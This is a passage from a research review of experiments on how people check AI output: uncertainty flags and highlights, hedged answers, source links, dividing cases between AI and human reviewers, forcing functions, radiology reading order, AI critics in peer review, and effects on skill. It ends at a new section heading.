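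Doctors who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is good evidence that the package helped, but the benefit could be anywhere from barely noticeable to large. In the 2025 trial, flawed advice had lowered scores by 14.0 points, so the cues might recover about half of that loss, although the two trials used different versions of ChatGPT.

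The score covers much more than whether a doctor accepted a wrong answer. In the registry entry as reproduced by Syfrah (2026), a trial-listing site, doctors earn up to 18 points per case for the final diagnosis. They also earn single points for plausible alternatives, findings that support or oppose each one, and sensible next steps. The score also averages results across cases with sound and flawed advice. If the whole gain came from the three cases with flawed advice, the gain on those cases would be about 15 points. Readers can't tell from the average how many wrong recommendations doctors accepted or how many right ones they rejected. Neither registered outcome measures time.

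The trial also can't show which cue helped, because every doctor in the treatment group saw both and every doctor in the control group saw neither. The benchmark figure alone might have helped by making doctors more suspicious of all six recommendations, in which case a sentence about ChatGPT's accuracy would have been enough. Or the traffic light alone might have helped by pointing to the flawed cases. The cues could also work only in combination, since the benchmark shows doctors what counts as a low rating. To separate these effects, Qazi and colleagues would have needed two more groups, one with only the benchmark and one with only the light.

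The planted errors may have made the traffic light look more reliable than it would be in a clinic. The researchers created these errors by altering recommendations, so the three models had a good chance of rating the altered ones low. A mistake that all three would have made themselves could get a high rating from each. GPT-5.1 was also rating advice from its own family of models.

### Highlighted code, figures and sentences

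The first experiments with highlights showed that their effect depends heavily on what they mark. Vasconcelos and colleagues gave 30 programmers at a large technology company three short programs containing errors, all written by OpenAI's Codex. Each programmer corrected one program without highlights, one with low-probability tokens highlighted, and one with the tokens people were most likely to change highlighted.

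For these last highlights, the researchers marked a token if at least four of six other programmers had changed it while correcting the same program with the help of tests. An ordinary tool would not have this information, so the result is closer to an upper limit than to what a product could do.

The programmers' code passed 30.0 percent of the tests with the probability highlights, 38.3 percent without highlights and 50.0 percent with the edit-based highlights. These differences were not statistically significant. The programmers took an average of 9.6 minutes with the probability highlights, 9.3 without highlights and 8.6 with the edit-based ones, and only the difference between the two kinds of highlight was clearly significant. A ten-minute limit cut off most programmers in the two slower conditions, so the real gap in time may be larger.

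The study recorded which tokens programmers left unchanged, rather than counting accepted and rejected outputs. Programmers left 53.5 percent of the most error-prone tokens unchanged when they had no highlights and 35.3 percent when they had the edit-based highlights. The probability highlights barely changed how often programmers edited the marked tokens. One programmer said there were so many of these highlights that they were noise.

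Highlights worked much better in Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023), *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*. They asked 120 people to compare pairs of cars using an AI search tool, which got the first two comparisons mostly right and the third mostly wrong. On the third, 26 percent of people without highlights chose the better car. This rose to 53 percent with red highlights on figures with a probability of 50 percent or less, and to 58 percent when the other figures were also highlighted in green. Accuracy on the first two comparisons stayed about the same, so there was no sign that the highlights made people reject correct answers.

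People with highlights took longer because they asked more questions. Among those who had put the whole comparison into their first query, 15 of 31 with highlights asked a meaningful follow-up in the third task, compared with 2 of 19 without. The test was unusually favourable to highlighting because the researchers had chosen an error on which the model was uncertain and had given the tool the right measurements for any later query. Anyone who noticed the red figure could therefore get the right measurements by asking again.

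The published version, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), also reports that the team had to use the older GPT-3 because OpenAI did not provide token probabilities for GPT-3.5. A flag based on these probabilities can be used only while the developer provides them.

Kamei and colleagues avoided that problem by comparing answers with documents. Twelve people answered quiz questions about fictional companies, which nobody could know anything about beforehand. They used AI answers, which often contained planted errors, and documents they could open with a button.

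| Display | Quiz answers that were right |
|---|---|
| No highlights | 78.1% |
| Doubtful sentences in one colour | 84.4% |
| Different colours for contradicted and unsupported sentences | 87.5% |
| Two colours and a written explanation | 86.9% |

Any highlighting was clearly better than none. The differences among the three kinds were small enough to be due to chance. On the trials that people finished in time, they took about 11 percent longer with two colours than with one. The study measured quiz answers, so it doesn't give separate rates for accepting wrong claims and rejecting right ones. It is still good evidence that people with no domain competence can use flags when the answer is in a document beside them.

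### When the AI says it is unsure

The wording of an answer strongly affects whether people rely on it. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that people relied on an answer 4 percent of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52 percent when it began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 88 percent when it began "I'm sure it's". It is therefore easy to make people trust an AI less, but much harder to limit that effect to the cases where it is wrong.

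Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people yes-or-no medical questions and allowed them to search the web. Some also saw an AI answer, which was wrong for half of the questions. People with no AI got 74.2 percent right, while those who saw AI answers that expressed no uncertainty got 63.9 percent. People got 72.8 percent right when some of the AI answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but". With impersonal phrases such as "It's unclear, but", they got 67.9 percent, which was not a significant improvement over answers without such phrases.

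The next table compares answers with and without a hedge inside each of the two hedging groups.

| Answer | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Minutes per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal wording, no hedge | 56.4% | 7.8% | 2.00 |
| Personal wording, hedged | 48.0% | 10.8% | 2.19 |
| Impersonal wording, no hedge | 67.2% | 5.2% | 1.84 |
| Impersonal wording, hedged | 52.0% | 16.9% | 2.23 |

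When people saw a hedge, they rejected more wrong answers but also more right ones. The d′ calculated from these figures hardly changes with the personal wording (1.26 to 1.29) and falls with the impersonal wording (1.18 to 0.91). The hedges seem to have worked mainly by making people stricter. These are exploratory estimates, so small differences in d′ mean little.

Being stricter improves people's accuracy when half of the AI's answers are wrong, but can reduce it when few are. If only 5 percent of answers were wrong and people responded to the impersonal hedge in the same way, they would get 91.7 percent of unhedged questions right and 81.3 percent of hedged ones. A developer would therefore need to attach hedges mostly to wrong answers. People who saw the personal hedges were also less willing to use the system again, which gives a company a commercial reason to leave those hedges out.

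Villavicencio and colleagues adapted this design for newer kinds of flag. They gave 192 people without medical jobs eight difficult medical questions, with answers from GPT-4o-mini that were wrong half the time. One group saw no flags, another saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer, a third saw a diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning, and a fourth saw the answer with uncertain words shaded.

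| Display | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No flags | 51.7% | 17.3% | 0.90 |
| One score | 55.1% | 23.4% | 0.60 |
| A score for each step | 51.9% | 18.0% | 0.87 |
| Shaded words | 57.3% | 11.4% | 1.02 |

None of the displays significantly changed accuracy or the time people took. Shading words raised people's overall rate of agreement with the AI from 67.4 to 73.0 percent, but the study found no significant evidence that any display changed how well they told right answers from wrong ones. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the scores were often overconfident and the questions very hard. One participant reported carefully checking everything online and still got half the answers wrong.

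A medical website can be much harder to use than a company document written to contain the answer, which may explain why Kamei's participants gained from flags and these participants did not. Better scores might not have been enough either. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) cites earlier research in which confidence scores made people's trust more appropriate but did not improve their decisions, because people could not tell right answers from wrong ones with similar scores.

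### Links, explanations and lists of possible answers

Source links may help in a different way, by giving the reviewer some of the missing knowledge. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) tested links and explanations with 308 people. The questions were obscure, and fewer than half of the people in a pilot study knew the answer to any of them.

| Display | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Minutes when AI was wrong | Minutes when AI was right |
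|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 78.2% | 32.8% | 0.89 | 1.05 |
| With an explanation | 82.8% | 21.8% | 1.05 | 1.08 |
| With source links | 68.2% | 26.6% | 1.39 | 1.24 |
| With both | 76.9% | 20.1% | 1.44 | 1.30 |

Links reduced both kinds of mistake. People spent about half a minute longer on wrong answers that came with links, perhaps because some found a conflict and tried to resolve it. Their performance, measured by d′, rose from −0.33 to 0.15. It started below zero because most people get such questions wrong.

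However, people with links still accepted two-thirds of the wrong answers, and they opened a link only about 28 percent of the time. Some participants said that the mere presence of links made an answer seem more credible. The links in this experiment were real and mostly accurate, but an invented reference like those in the Deloitte report could make an answer seem just as credible without any source to support it.

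Explanations mainly made people more likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. They increased acceptance of right answers by 11 points and of wrong ones by about 5. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, alongside population figures that put the share at about half. People were more accurate when an explanation contained such a contradiction, so explanations can expose an error when a non-specialist can see the flaw.

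The 2026 studies give little reason to expect that adding explanations to highlights improves checking. Kamei's participants ranked the version with explanations most useful, but they didn't answer the quiz better with it than with two colours alone. They also opened the source documents less often, about 9 times instead of 12 per 20 sets of three questions, though the statistical evidence for this difference is weak. In Villavicencio's experiment, people clicked a link on 31.8 percent of questions with the diagram of reasoning steps, compared with 55.7 percent without it. An organisation that chooses the display its reviewers like best could easily end up with one that discourages checking.

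Prediction sets take another approach by listing several possible answers. To build one, developers take past cases with known answers and find a score that the right answer reached in, say, 90 percent of them. In a new case, the software lists every answer that reaches that score. A long list shows the reviewer that the case is uncertain.

The 90 percent is an average, and it holds only if new cases resemble the old ones. In 200 cases, about 20 lists would omit the right answer, and nothing would show the reviewer which ones. Yu and colleagues gave doctors a simpler list, with a fixed length of ten diagnoses and no such guarantee, and it was of little use when it omitted the right diagnosis. A guarantee would make these omissions rarer but no easier to spot. The study can't show how often a longer list would lead doctors to reject a right answer or how much of their time it would take.

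### Whether unmarked text gains unearned trust

The main objection to flags is that reviewers may treat unflagged text as checked. *SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a method for flagging parts of a text, raises this problem itself. The problem is worst for confident errors, which get no flag because the model repeats them every time.

The code experiment shows little sign of the problem raised in the objection, that programmers trust unmarked code more when other code is highlighted. With edit-based highlights, programmers left 87.1 percent of the unhighlighted tokens unchanged. Without highlights, they left 79.3 percent of all tokens unchanged, but that figure includes the most error-prone tokens, which the highlights would have marked. The survival rates imply that these made up about 23 percent of all tokens. Without highlights, programmers left 53.5 percent of them unchanged, so they must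 have left about 87 percent of the other tokens unchanged, which is almost exactly the rate with highlights.

Kim's results support the same conclusion. People who never saw a hedge accepted 67.0 percent of wrong answers. People who saw hedges on other answers accepted 67.2 percent of the unhedged wrong answers when the hedges were worded impersonally and 56.4 percent when they were worded personally. If the lack of a hedge had made answers look safer, these figures should have been clearly higher than 67.0 percent.

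The evidence from images is more worrying, because the British screening readers did worse with the AI than without it on the cancers it left unmarked. The shaded words in Villavicencio's study may also have reassured people, since acceptance of wrong answers rose from 51.7 to 57.3 percent, but the study didn't test whether the unshaded words caused the increase.

Wrong flags can also directly cause mistakes. Kamei and colleagues reversed the labels on ten sets of questions, and people got 78.6 percent of those questions right, compared with 90.0 percent on ten sets with ordinary labels. The two groups of questions were different and came at the end of a long session, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The reversed labels also combined missed errors with false alarms, so the harm from false sentences that looked safe can't be measured separately.

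Flags can still be worthwhile even if reviewers check only the flagged claims, provided the flags mark enough of the errors. In the example with 200 claims, the stronger reviewer catches 63 percent of all errors this way, which is an improvement if that reviewer used to read everything and catch half. If the flags marked only 10 of the 20 false claims instead of 14, the reviewer would catch 45 percent and do worse than before. An organisation can estimate these figures by planting errors, as long as some of them are ones its flagging software is likely to miss.

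### Whether experts gain more than non-experts

Flags help the stronger reviewer more if both reviewers would otherwise choose claims at random. In the example, flags add 9 caught errors for the stronger reviewer and 4 for the weaker one. But experts rarely choose at random. Rudge, for instance, picked out the preposterous book title without any software. If the stronger reviewer's own suspicions would have led them to 10 of the 20 false claims, they would catch 9 without flags and 12.6 with them. That gain of 3.6 is slightly less than the weaker reviewer's gain of 4. Experts may therefore catch more errors than non-experts with or without flags, but gain no more from them.

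The experiments can't settle this because most tested one kind of person each. Kim's and Villavicencio's participants were lay people answering medical questions, and Kamei's participants could not have known the subject. Half of the programmers in the code experiment had more than five years of experience with the language, but the main results combine them with beginners. Qazi and colleagues planned to compare doctors by experience, but with only 72 doctors they would be able to detect only a large difference.

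Explanations seem to affect experts and non-experts differently. Columbia DBMI reports that in the skin disease study by Xu and colleagues, physicians tended to use an explanation to check their thinking, while lay people tended to adopt it as their own. Physicians deferred more to the AI when they saw its answer first, so the order of the work can weaken an expert's advantage even when the display stays the same.

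## Experiments on which cases people review and in what order

Flags only suggest where to look, and reviewers still handle every case. Under selective delegation, an organisation lets the AI decide some cases alone and sends the rest to people. It can also choose whether reviewers see the AI's answer before or after they form their own. Both choices matter more as AI becomes better at the task than its reviewers, because a reviewer with the final say can then make the result worse.

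### When adding a person lowers accuracy

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g) better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of people or AI alone. In more than 95 percent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much as a reviewer does.

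How well people and AI did together depended mainly on which was better at the task alone. The combination beat both when people outperformed the AI (an effect size of 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people (an effect size of 0.54). One team showed this with three tasks that used the same interface and an equally accurate AI. On bird photographs, the AI scored 73 percent, people scored 81 percent, and people with the AI scored 90 percent. On fake hotel reviews, people scored 55 percent alone and 69 percent with the AI, still below the AI's 73 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

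Most of this research predates generative AI, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the shortfall disappeared when Vaccaro and colleagues looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023. It reappeared in October 2026 in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which used AI agents to collect and analyse experiments with generative AI. Across 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53. Only 171 comparisons also measured the AI alone, and in these the combination fell 0.35 short of the better of people alone and AI alone (95 percent confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52). Results were better where people and AI handled different parts of the task, but other differences between the experiments could explain this.

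*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) found the same pattern in medicine. Doctors and AI together did better than either alone in three of seven datasets. In the other four, the AI did better than unaided doctors, and the doctors did not correct enough of its errors.

These averages may be too pessimistic about people who have a chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that only 10 had told participants the right answer after each case. When participants received both this feedback and AI explanations, people working with AI tended to outperform the better of the person or the AI alone, by 0.30, though the interval included zero. When they received explanations without feedback, they fell short of that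 benchmark by 0.31. No study had randomly assigned feedback, so the evidence that it helps is promising but tentative. Reviewers in ordinary work also seldom learn which of their decisions were wrong, so the result without feedback may be more realistic for them.

### A rule for dividing the cases

If people improve some of the AI's decisions and worsen others, an organisation needs a way to tell these cases apart. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, developed a method for questions with two possible answers, and extended the work in an August 2026 version.

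Suppose an AI gives a calibrated probability x that a statement is true. If the AI decides alone, it answers "true" when x is above one half and "false" when x is below it, and is right with probability max{x, 1−x}. A person who sees x classifies the statement correctly with probability V(x). Automating the decision gives more correct answers than leaving it to the person wherever V(x) is below max{x, 1−x}. The table compares the two probabilities for some values from the experiment described below.

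| AI's probability that the statement is true | AI alone is right | Person shown this probability is right | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 76% | 73% | AI alone |
| 0.50 | 50% | 62% | Person |
| 0.57 | 57% | 64% | Person |
| 0.81 | 81% | 79% | AI alone |

A perfectly rational person would never do worse than the AI, because they could copy its answer unless they had good reason not to. So when V(x) falls below max{x, 1−x}, people are giving the AI's probability too little weight compared with their own impressions.

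The same function can predict how accurate people would be with untested displays, assuming that accuracy depends only on the probability they see. People shown 0.7 would then have to be equally accurate whether every statement behind that number has a probability of 0.7 or half have 0.5 and half have 0.9.

In the experiment, V was lowest near the middle and curved upwards on both sides, which favours showing exact probabilities. For example, people who see probabilities of 0.24 and 0.81 for two statements get an average of 76 percent right. If they saw only the average of 0.525 for both, they would get between 62 and 64 percent right.

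### Testing the rule on fact-checkers

In July 2024, Agarwal and colleagues had 1,501 American adults judge 30 statements each. The statements, 65 percent of which were true, came from a database of claims based on Wikipedia. GPT-4o estimated the probability that each statement was true without access to the internet, and the researchers calibrated these estimates against the known answers. Participants could search the web. They earned 35 cents for each right answer and could win another $20, with better odds for more accurate assessments.

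Participants got 73.5 percent right, almost the same as the 73.3 percent GPT-4o would have scored alone. But they did worse than GPT-4o when its probability was below 0.33 or above 0.69, and better when it was in between.

In September 2024, about 2,000 new participants tried five policies chosen using these results. Under the "stoplight" policy, participants saw one of only three probabilities, 0.24 for "likely false", 0.57 for "uncertain" or 0.81 for "likely true". The times in the table are averages over all statements, counting those the AI decided alone as zero.

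| Policy | Predicted accuracy | Actual accuracy | Seconds of human time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI decides clear cases, people decide the rest and see its probability | 75.1% | 74.9% | 20.0 |
| AI decides clear cases, people decide the rest without AI help | 74.8% | 74.7% | 16.0 |
| People decide everything and see the AI's probability | 73.5% | 72.3% | 44.6 |
| People decide everything with the stoplight | 73.2% | 72.5% | 44.6 |
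| People decide everything without AI help | 67.3% | 68.9% | 48.3 |

Every prediction was within 1.6 percentage points of the result. The largest error was for people working without AI, who did better than predicted, probably because statements that are clear to the AI are also somewhat easier for people. The method's assumption is therefore not exactly true, but it was close enough to rank the policies that mattered. These results are strong evidence that the method works for this task.

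The best policy beat full automation by 1.6 points, so people contributed something. It also beat giving people every statement with AI help by 2.6 points, and took less than half the time. Nearly all of the benefit came from dividing the statements between people and the AI. Showing people the AI's probability on the statements they received added just 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. The AI was unsure about these statements, so its probability gave people little information.

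AI help was valuable when people had to decide every case, and the stoplight display then worked as well as the exact probability. An organisation that cannot legally automate decisions may therefore need only a simple display.

### Too much trust in their own judgement

People who underuse an AI's advice may distrust the AI or overrate themselves. To tell these explanations apart, Agarwal and colleagues measured how informative people's own judgements were without AI. They then measured how closely people followed Bayes' rule when combining these judgements with the AI's probability.

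The odds that a statement is true are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. If true and false statements are equally common and the person's evidence is independent of the AI's, a rational person multiplies their own odds by the AI's. In a simple version of the model, participants instead raised the AI's odds to the power 0.8 and their own to the power 1.6 before multiplying, which gave slightly too little weight to the AI and far too much to themselves.

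Suppose the AI gives a statement a 35 percent chance of being true, and a person's own research points to 60 percent. Bayes' rule combines these into about 45 percent, so the person should answer "false". With the participants' weights, the result is 54 percent, so the person answers "true" and wrongly overrules the AI.

Correcting people's overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting their neglect of the AI would have raised it by 0.1. Warning them not to trust the AI too much would have been the wrong advice. Of the statements that participants called definitely false, 29 percent were true. They remained overconfident even though they saw the right answer after each of a few dozen statements.

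### The same task with a stronger AI

GPT-4o is now an old model. In the August 2026 version, Agarwal and colleagues replaced its probabilities with those of GPT-5.6 Sol on 5,000 of the statements and recalculated the best division, using the V they had measured in 2024.

| AI | AI decides everything | People decide everything and see its probability | Best division | Statements sent to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
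| GPT-4o | 73.3% | 74.1% | 75.7% | 45.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with web search | 86.4% | 83.0% | 86.7% | 13.9% |

People still receive about one statement in seven, but the gain over full automation, calculated before rounding, falls from 2.3 points to 0.4. On most of these statements, a person is barely better than the AI. If people had the final say on every statement, accuracy would be more than three points lower than under full automation.

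Even the 0.4 points may be too high. GPT-4o had no internet access, so a person with a search engine could often settle statements that it could not. If GPT-5.6 Sol still has low confidence after searching the web, the statement is probably harder for a person too, and V would be lower than it was in 2024. The researchers also checked 20 of the model's apparent errors and found that the database's answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12, so the model is probably more accurate than 86.4 percent.

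Selective delegation also limits which errors a reviewer could catch. Under the best division, about 13 of every 100 answers would still be wrong by the database's standard. People got 62 to 69 percent right on the kind of statement they would receive, so their mistakes would account for only four or five of those errors. The other eight or nine would be in statements the AI decided alone, which reviewers would never see.

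### What would change for specialists

The participants were lay people who spent about 47 seconds on each statement in the first stage. Specialists know more, so their V should be higher and they should receive more cases. If a specialist gets 90 percent of cases right regardless of the AI's probability, the AI should decide alone only when that probability is below 0.1 or above 0.9. With the lay participants, the AI decided alone below 0.33 or above 0.69.

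But specialists don't necessarily use AI well. Moehring and others gave hundreds of professional radiologists an AI that was better than about three-quarters of them. According to Wharton, the radiologists did no better on average with it than without it. In the same kind of model as before, their judgments corresponded to raising the AI's odds to the power 0.26 and their own to the power 0.87. They heavily discounted the AI but, unlike the fact-checkers, didn't overrate themselves.

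The radiologists also counted some evidence twice. If a radiologist and an AI both base their judgments on the same shadow on a scan, the AI's agreement adds little, but the radiologists treated it as a separate opinion. Moehring suggests that a slightly weaker AI could help more if it used information the doctor did not already have.

Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs do the reverse. That is a reasonable guess, but it rests on two experiments with very different tasks. It can be true even though Dratsch found that radiologists often followed wrong suggestions, because a doctor can give good advice too little weight on average and still give up a correct answer when a particular suggestion is wrong.

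A hospital would therefore have to measure V for its own specialists instead of copying the fact-checkers' thresholds. It would also have to decide what to maximise. The experiment counted every mistake equally, but a missed cancer is much worse than an unnecessary second scan. The method allows other goals, and a hospital that gave missed cancers more weight would have reason to set a different threshold for letting software clear a scan alone.

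### Recruiters who relaxed with a better AI

An AI can also reduce accuracy by changing how hard people work. Dell'Acqua's 2022 paper *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* describes a model in which a recruiter can either accept the AI's assessment of a candidate or spend effort to find out the truth for certain. Suppose a right decision is worth 1 to the recruiter and the effort of checking subtracts 0.1. If the AI makes the recruiter 85 percent sure, checking is worthwhile, and the decision is always right. If a better AI makes the recruiter 92 percent sure, checking isn't worth the effort, and the decision is right only 92 percent of the time.

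Dell'Acqua tested this with 181 professional recruiters, who each assessed 44 applications for a software job. He asked them to judge candidates only on mathematical ability and scored their choices against the candidates' real test results. He randomly assigned each recruiter a perfect AI, a good one, a weaker one or none, and told them which kind they had.

Recruiters with the better AI spent less time on each application, followed its recommendations more automatically and were less accurate than those with the weaker AI. This result came mainly from experienced recruiters, who improved on the weaker AI's advice but did worse than inexperienced colleagues when using the better AI. Experience was therefore a handicap with the better AI, at least when it was good enough that following it was the right choice.

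Agarwal and colleagues found that seeing the AI's probability reduced fact-checkers' effort by 9 to 11 percent, while a more precise AI reduced effort by almost 40 percent in Dell'Acqua's experiment. The fact-checkers saw a separate probability for each statement, and they cut their effort mostly on statements where the AI was nearly certain and their own research mattered least. The lost effort lowered the accuracy of their own judgements by only an estimated 0.1 points overall and 2.7 points on statements that the AI rated as probably false.

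The two results are compatible, since a better AI lowers joint accuracy only if people cut back their effort a lot and that effort would have been valuable. Dell'Acqua's experienced recruiters had more to contribute than lay people with a search engine. Inattention may therefore reduce accuracy most when reviewers are skilled, though neither study tested this directly.

### Making people judge before they see the AI's answer

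People who see the AI's answer first may never form their own view. Designers can prevent this with a forcing function, a step that interrupts automatic acceptance. Medicine and aviation have long used such steps, including checklists and diagnostic time-outs, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026).

In a 2021 online experiment, 199 people looked at pictures of meals and picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, with help from a simulated AI that was wrong a quarter of the time. Some saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to make a first choice, wait 30 seconds or click a button before they saw the suggestion.

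| Design | Right answers when the AI was wrong | Right answers overall |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | 42% |
| Suggestion shown immediately | 8% | 56% |
| Forcing functions | 27% | 57% |

The forcing functions more than tripled the share of right answers when the AI was wrong, but people using them still did far worse on those questions than people who had no AI. Requiring people to make a first choice was not significantly better than requiring them to wait or click a button. People who enjoy demanding thinking benefited most. Participants found the forcing functions more complex to use.

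Overall accuracy hardly changed, which implies that people did worse when the AI was right, offsetting their gains when it was wrong. The averages suggest that when the AI was right, people were right about 67 percent of the time with a forcing function and 72 percent without one. If these rough figures held for an AI that erred only 5 percent of the time, forcing functions would reduce overall accuracy from about 69 to 65 percent. Forcing functions make most sense where errors are common or where missing an error does much more harm than rejecting a right answer.

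Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing functions did not reduce the influence of biased AI advice on judgements of whether psychiatric patients would become violent. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested a milder forcing function, which gave people part of an explanation and left them to work out the rest. This reduced reliance on wrong suggestions when people looked for the shortest path through a network or corrected short texts. *AI Watchdog* also reports that partial solutions have worked less well than complete ones, and that explanations help only when checking the answer takes less effort than solving the problem.

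Making a judgement before seeing the AI's answer is useful only if the person knows enough to make a good one. The dermatologists in Chanda's study first answered alone, and their answers were right often enough to be worth keeping when the AI disagreed. A manager who has never studied law can write down a first opinion of a legal argument, but comparing it with the AI's will not show which is wrong.

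### Reading a scan before or after the AI

Radiology has two standard ways of ordering the radiologist's reading and the AI's output. When AI acts as a second reader, the radiologist first reads the scan alone and then looks at the AI's marks. In concurrent reading, the radiologist sees the marks from the start.

In *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, Singh, Gunda and colleagues (2026) reviewed seven studies of nodules on lung scans. Nodules are small spots that can be an early sign of cancer.

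| Order | Nodules found without AI | Nodules found with AI | Change in reading time per scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI as second reader | 21–73% | 38–86% | 78 seconds longer (58 shorter to 213 longer) |
| Concurrent reading | 64–72% | 80–84% | 11 seconds shorter (499 shorter to 476 longer) |

AI helped radiologists find more nodules in both arrangements. It also tended to increase false alarms, by 0.05 to 1.86 per scan in four of the five studies that counted them.

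Only one study tested both orders, so the comparison provides little evidence about which is more accurate. The time estimates, shown with 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets, are also too imprecise to establish whether the order affects reading time. A second look probably takes some extra time, and an additional 78 seconds would be substantial because unaided readings in most of these studies lasted only two to four minutes. The studies date from 2010 to 2022, and some used older software.

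In second reading, the radiologist interprets the scan before seeing the AI's output, which leaves a record of their unaided judgment. If the hospital keeps these records, it can use them to check whether the radiologist's unaided performance is getting worse. Concurrent reading doesn't allow this check because the radiologist sees the AI's output from the start.

### Letting the AI and a person read separately

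In British breast screening, two people read each mammogram. If they disagree, an arbitration panel decides whether to recall the woman for more tests, and some centres also send it cases that both readers want to recall. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, tested what would happen if Google's AI replaced one reader. They used the records of 45,602 women from two London centres and had pairs of readers, drawn from a group of 22, arbitrate the cases again.

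| Measure | Two people | One person and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women with cancer recalled before arbitration | 55.7% | 65.4% |
| Women with cancer recalled after arbitration | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Women without cancer recalled before arbitration | 8.7% | 11.8% |
| Women without cancer recalled after arbitration | 3.5% | 3.2% |
| Readings by people | 91,204 | 45,602 |
| Arbitrations | 3,449 | 5,283 |

The detection rates look low because Warren and colleagues also counted cancers that appeared up to 39 months later, some of which nobody could have seen at the time. By this measure, the AI and one person did no worse than two people, within the margin the researchers had set. The number of readings halved, but arbitrations rose by 53 percent. If one arbitration takes as long as five readings, the counts in the table imply about a third less work. Warren and colleagues estimated the saving at 40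 percent.

With the AI, expert arbitration spared about 3,900 healthy women a recall, but it also cancelled the recalls of about 120 women with cancer. The d′ of the whole process rose from about 1.6 to 1.8, so the arbitrators were distinguishing women with cancer from healthy women, not merely recalling fewer women.

Arbitrators also discarded most of the AI's potential for early detection. The AI or the first reader had flagged 34 percent of the cancers that doctors later found at the next screening round, but only 8 percent were still flagged after arbitration. Arbitrators overruled the AI on 93 women who had cancer. Experts had recorded the cancer's true location for 84 of them. In 36 of these cases the AI had marked the wrong place, so the arbitrators had good reason to reject its evidence. In 24, it had marked only the cancer. More expertise might have helped arbitrators catch some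 of these cancers, but an early cancer can also be too faint for any specialist to recognise. Warren and colleagues think better explanations from the AI could help.

### AI that points out faults for the reviewer

An AI critic reads a piece of work and lists its faults. Unlike a flag, a criticism includes a reason the reviewer can examine, and it can point out something missing from the text. AI critics have been tested mainly in peer review, in which scientists assess each other's papers before publication.

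In an early trial at ICLR 2025, a large machine learning conference, a language model pointed out vague comments and misunderstandings in people's reviews. According to *More Criticism Does Not Make a Better Review* (2026), this feedback led reviewers to revise their reviews and engage more with the authors' replies. This shows that people respond to criticism from AI, but not that they catch more errors.

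At another conference, AAAI-26, AI wrote full reviews. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026), respondents said these reviews found technical mistakes that people had missed, but complained about their length, factual errors and shallow grasp of the field. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed human and AI reviews of papers from the *Nature* family of journals. One AI reviewer found that a paper's numbers were in the wrong order, which produced a physiologically impossible value. But the AI reviewers exaggerated the importance of minor points.

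In the newest measurement, *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (November 2026), Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to leading models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Together they caught 93, so using several critics can be worthwhile. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. Critics can in principle detect missing information, but they are still weak at it, as were some readers of the Langley answers.

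Litvak did not count false alarms, so nobody can calculate a d′ for these systems. Combining the systems' lists also combines their mistaken objections, so the reviewer's work shifts from finding faults to deciding which reported faults are real. That often takes domain competence.

Litvak's test also had no human reviewers, so it measures what critics find but not how people use those findings. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reports from a small feasibility study that a detailed AI critique can influence which issues human supervisors focus on. A reviewer who starts from the critic's list may therefore look less carefully for faults that aren't on it. Reading the work first would guard against this, but it would take up the time the critic was supposed to save.

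## Experiments on what people can do after AI help is withdrawn

Experiments with flags, forcing functions and critics mostly measure how people perform while the AI is running. An organisation also needs to know what its reviewers can do without AI, because software fails and someone who learned the job with AI may not know enough to check its output.

In these experiments, researchers randomly assign people to practise a task with or without AI, then take the AI away and test everyone on the same problems. Because the assignment is random, a gap in test scores probably comes from the AI and not from differences in talent. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) distinguishes performance during practice from learning, which lasts and carries over to new problems. AI can raise performance while learning stays the same or falls.

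This design can detect never-skilling on a small scale, but it provides little evidence about deskilling. Suppose nobody knows a subject at the start, and an hour later those who practised alone score 67 percent while those who had AI score 50 percent. Both groups have learned something, and nobody has lost a skill. A test taken minutes after the AI is withdrawn can also pick up temporary effects, such as annoyance at losing it. To measure whether expert skill fades, researchers would have to follow experts for months or years while some of them stopped practising the skill.

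### Programmers learning an unfamiliar library

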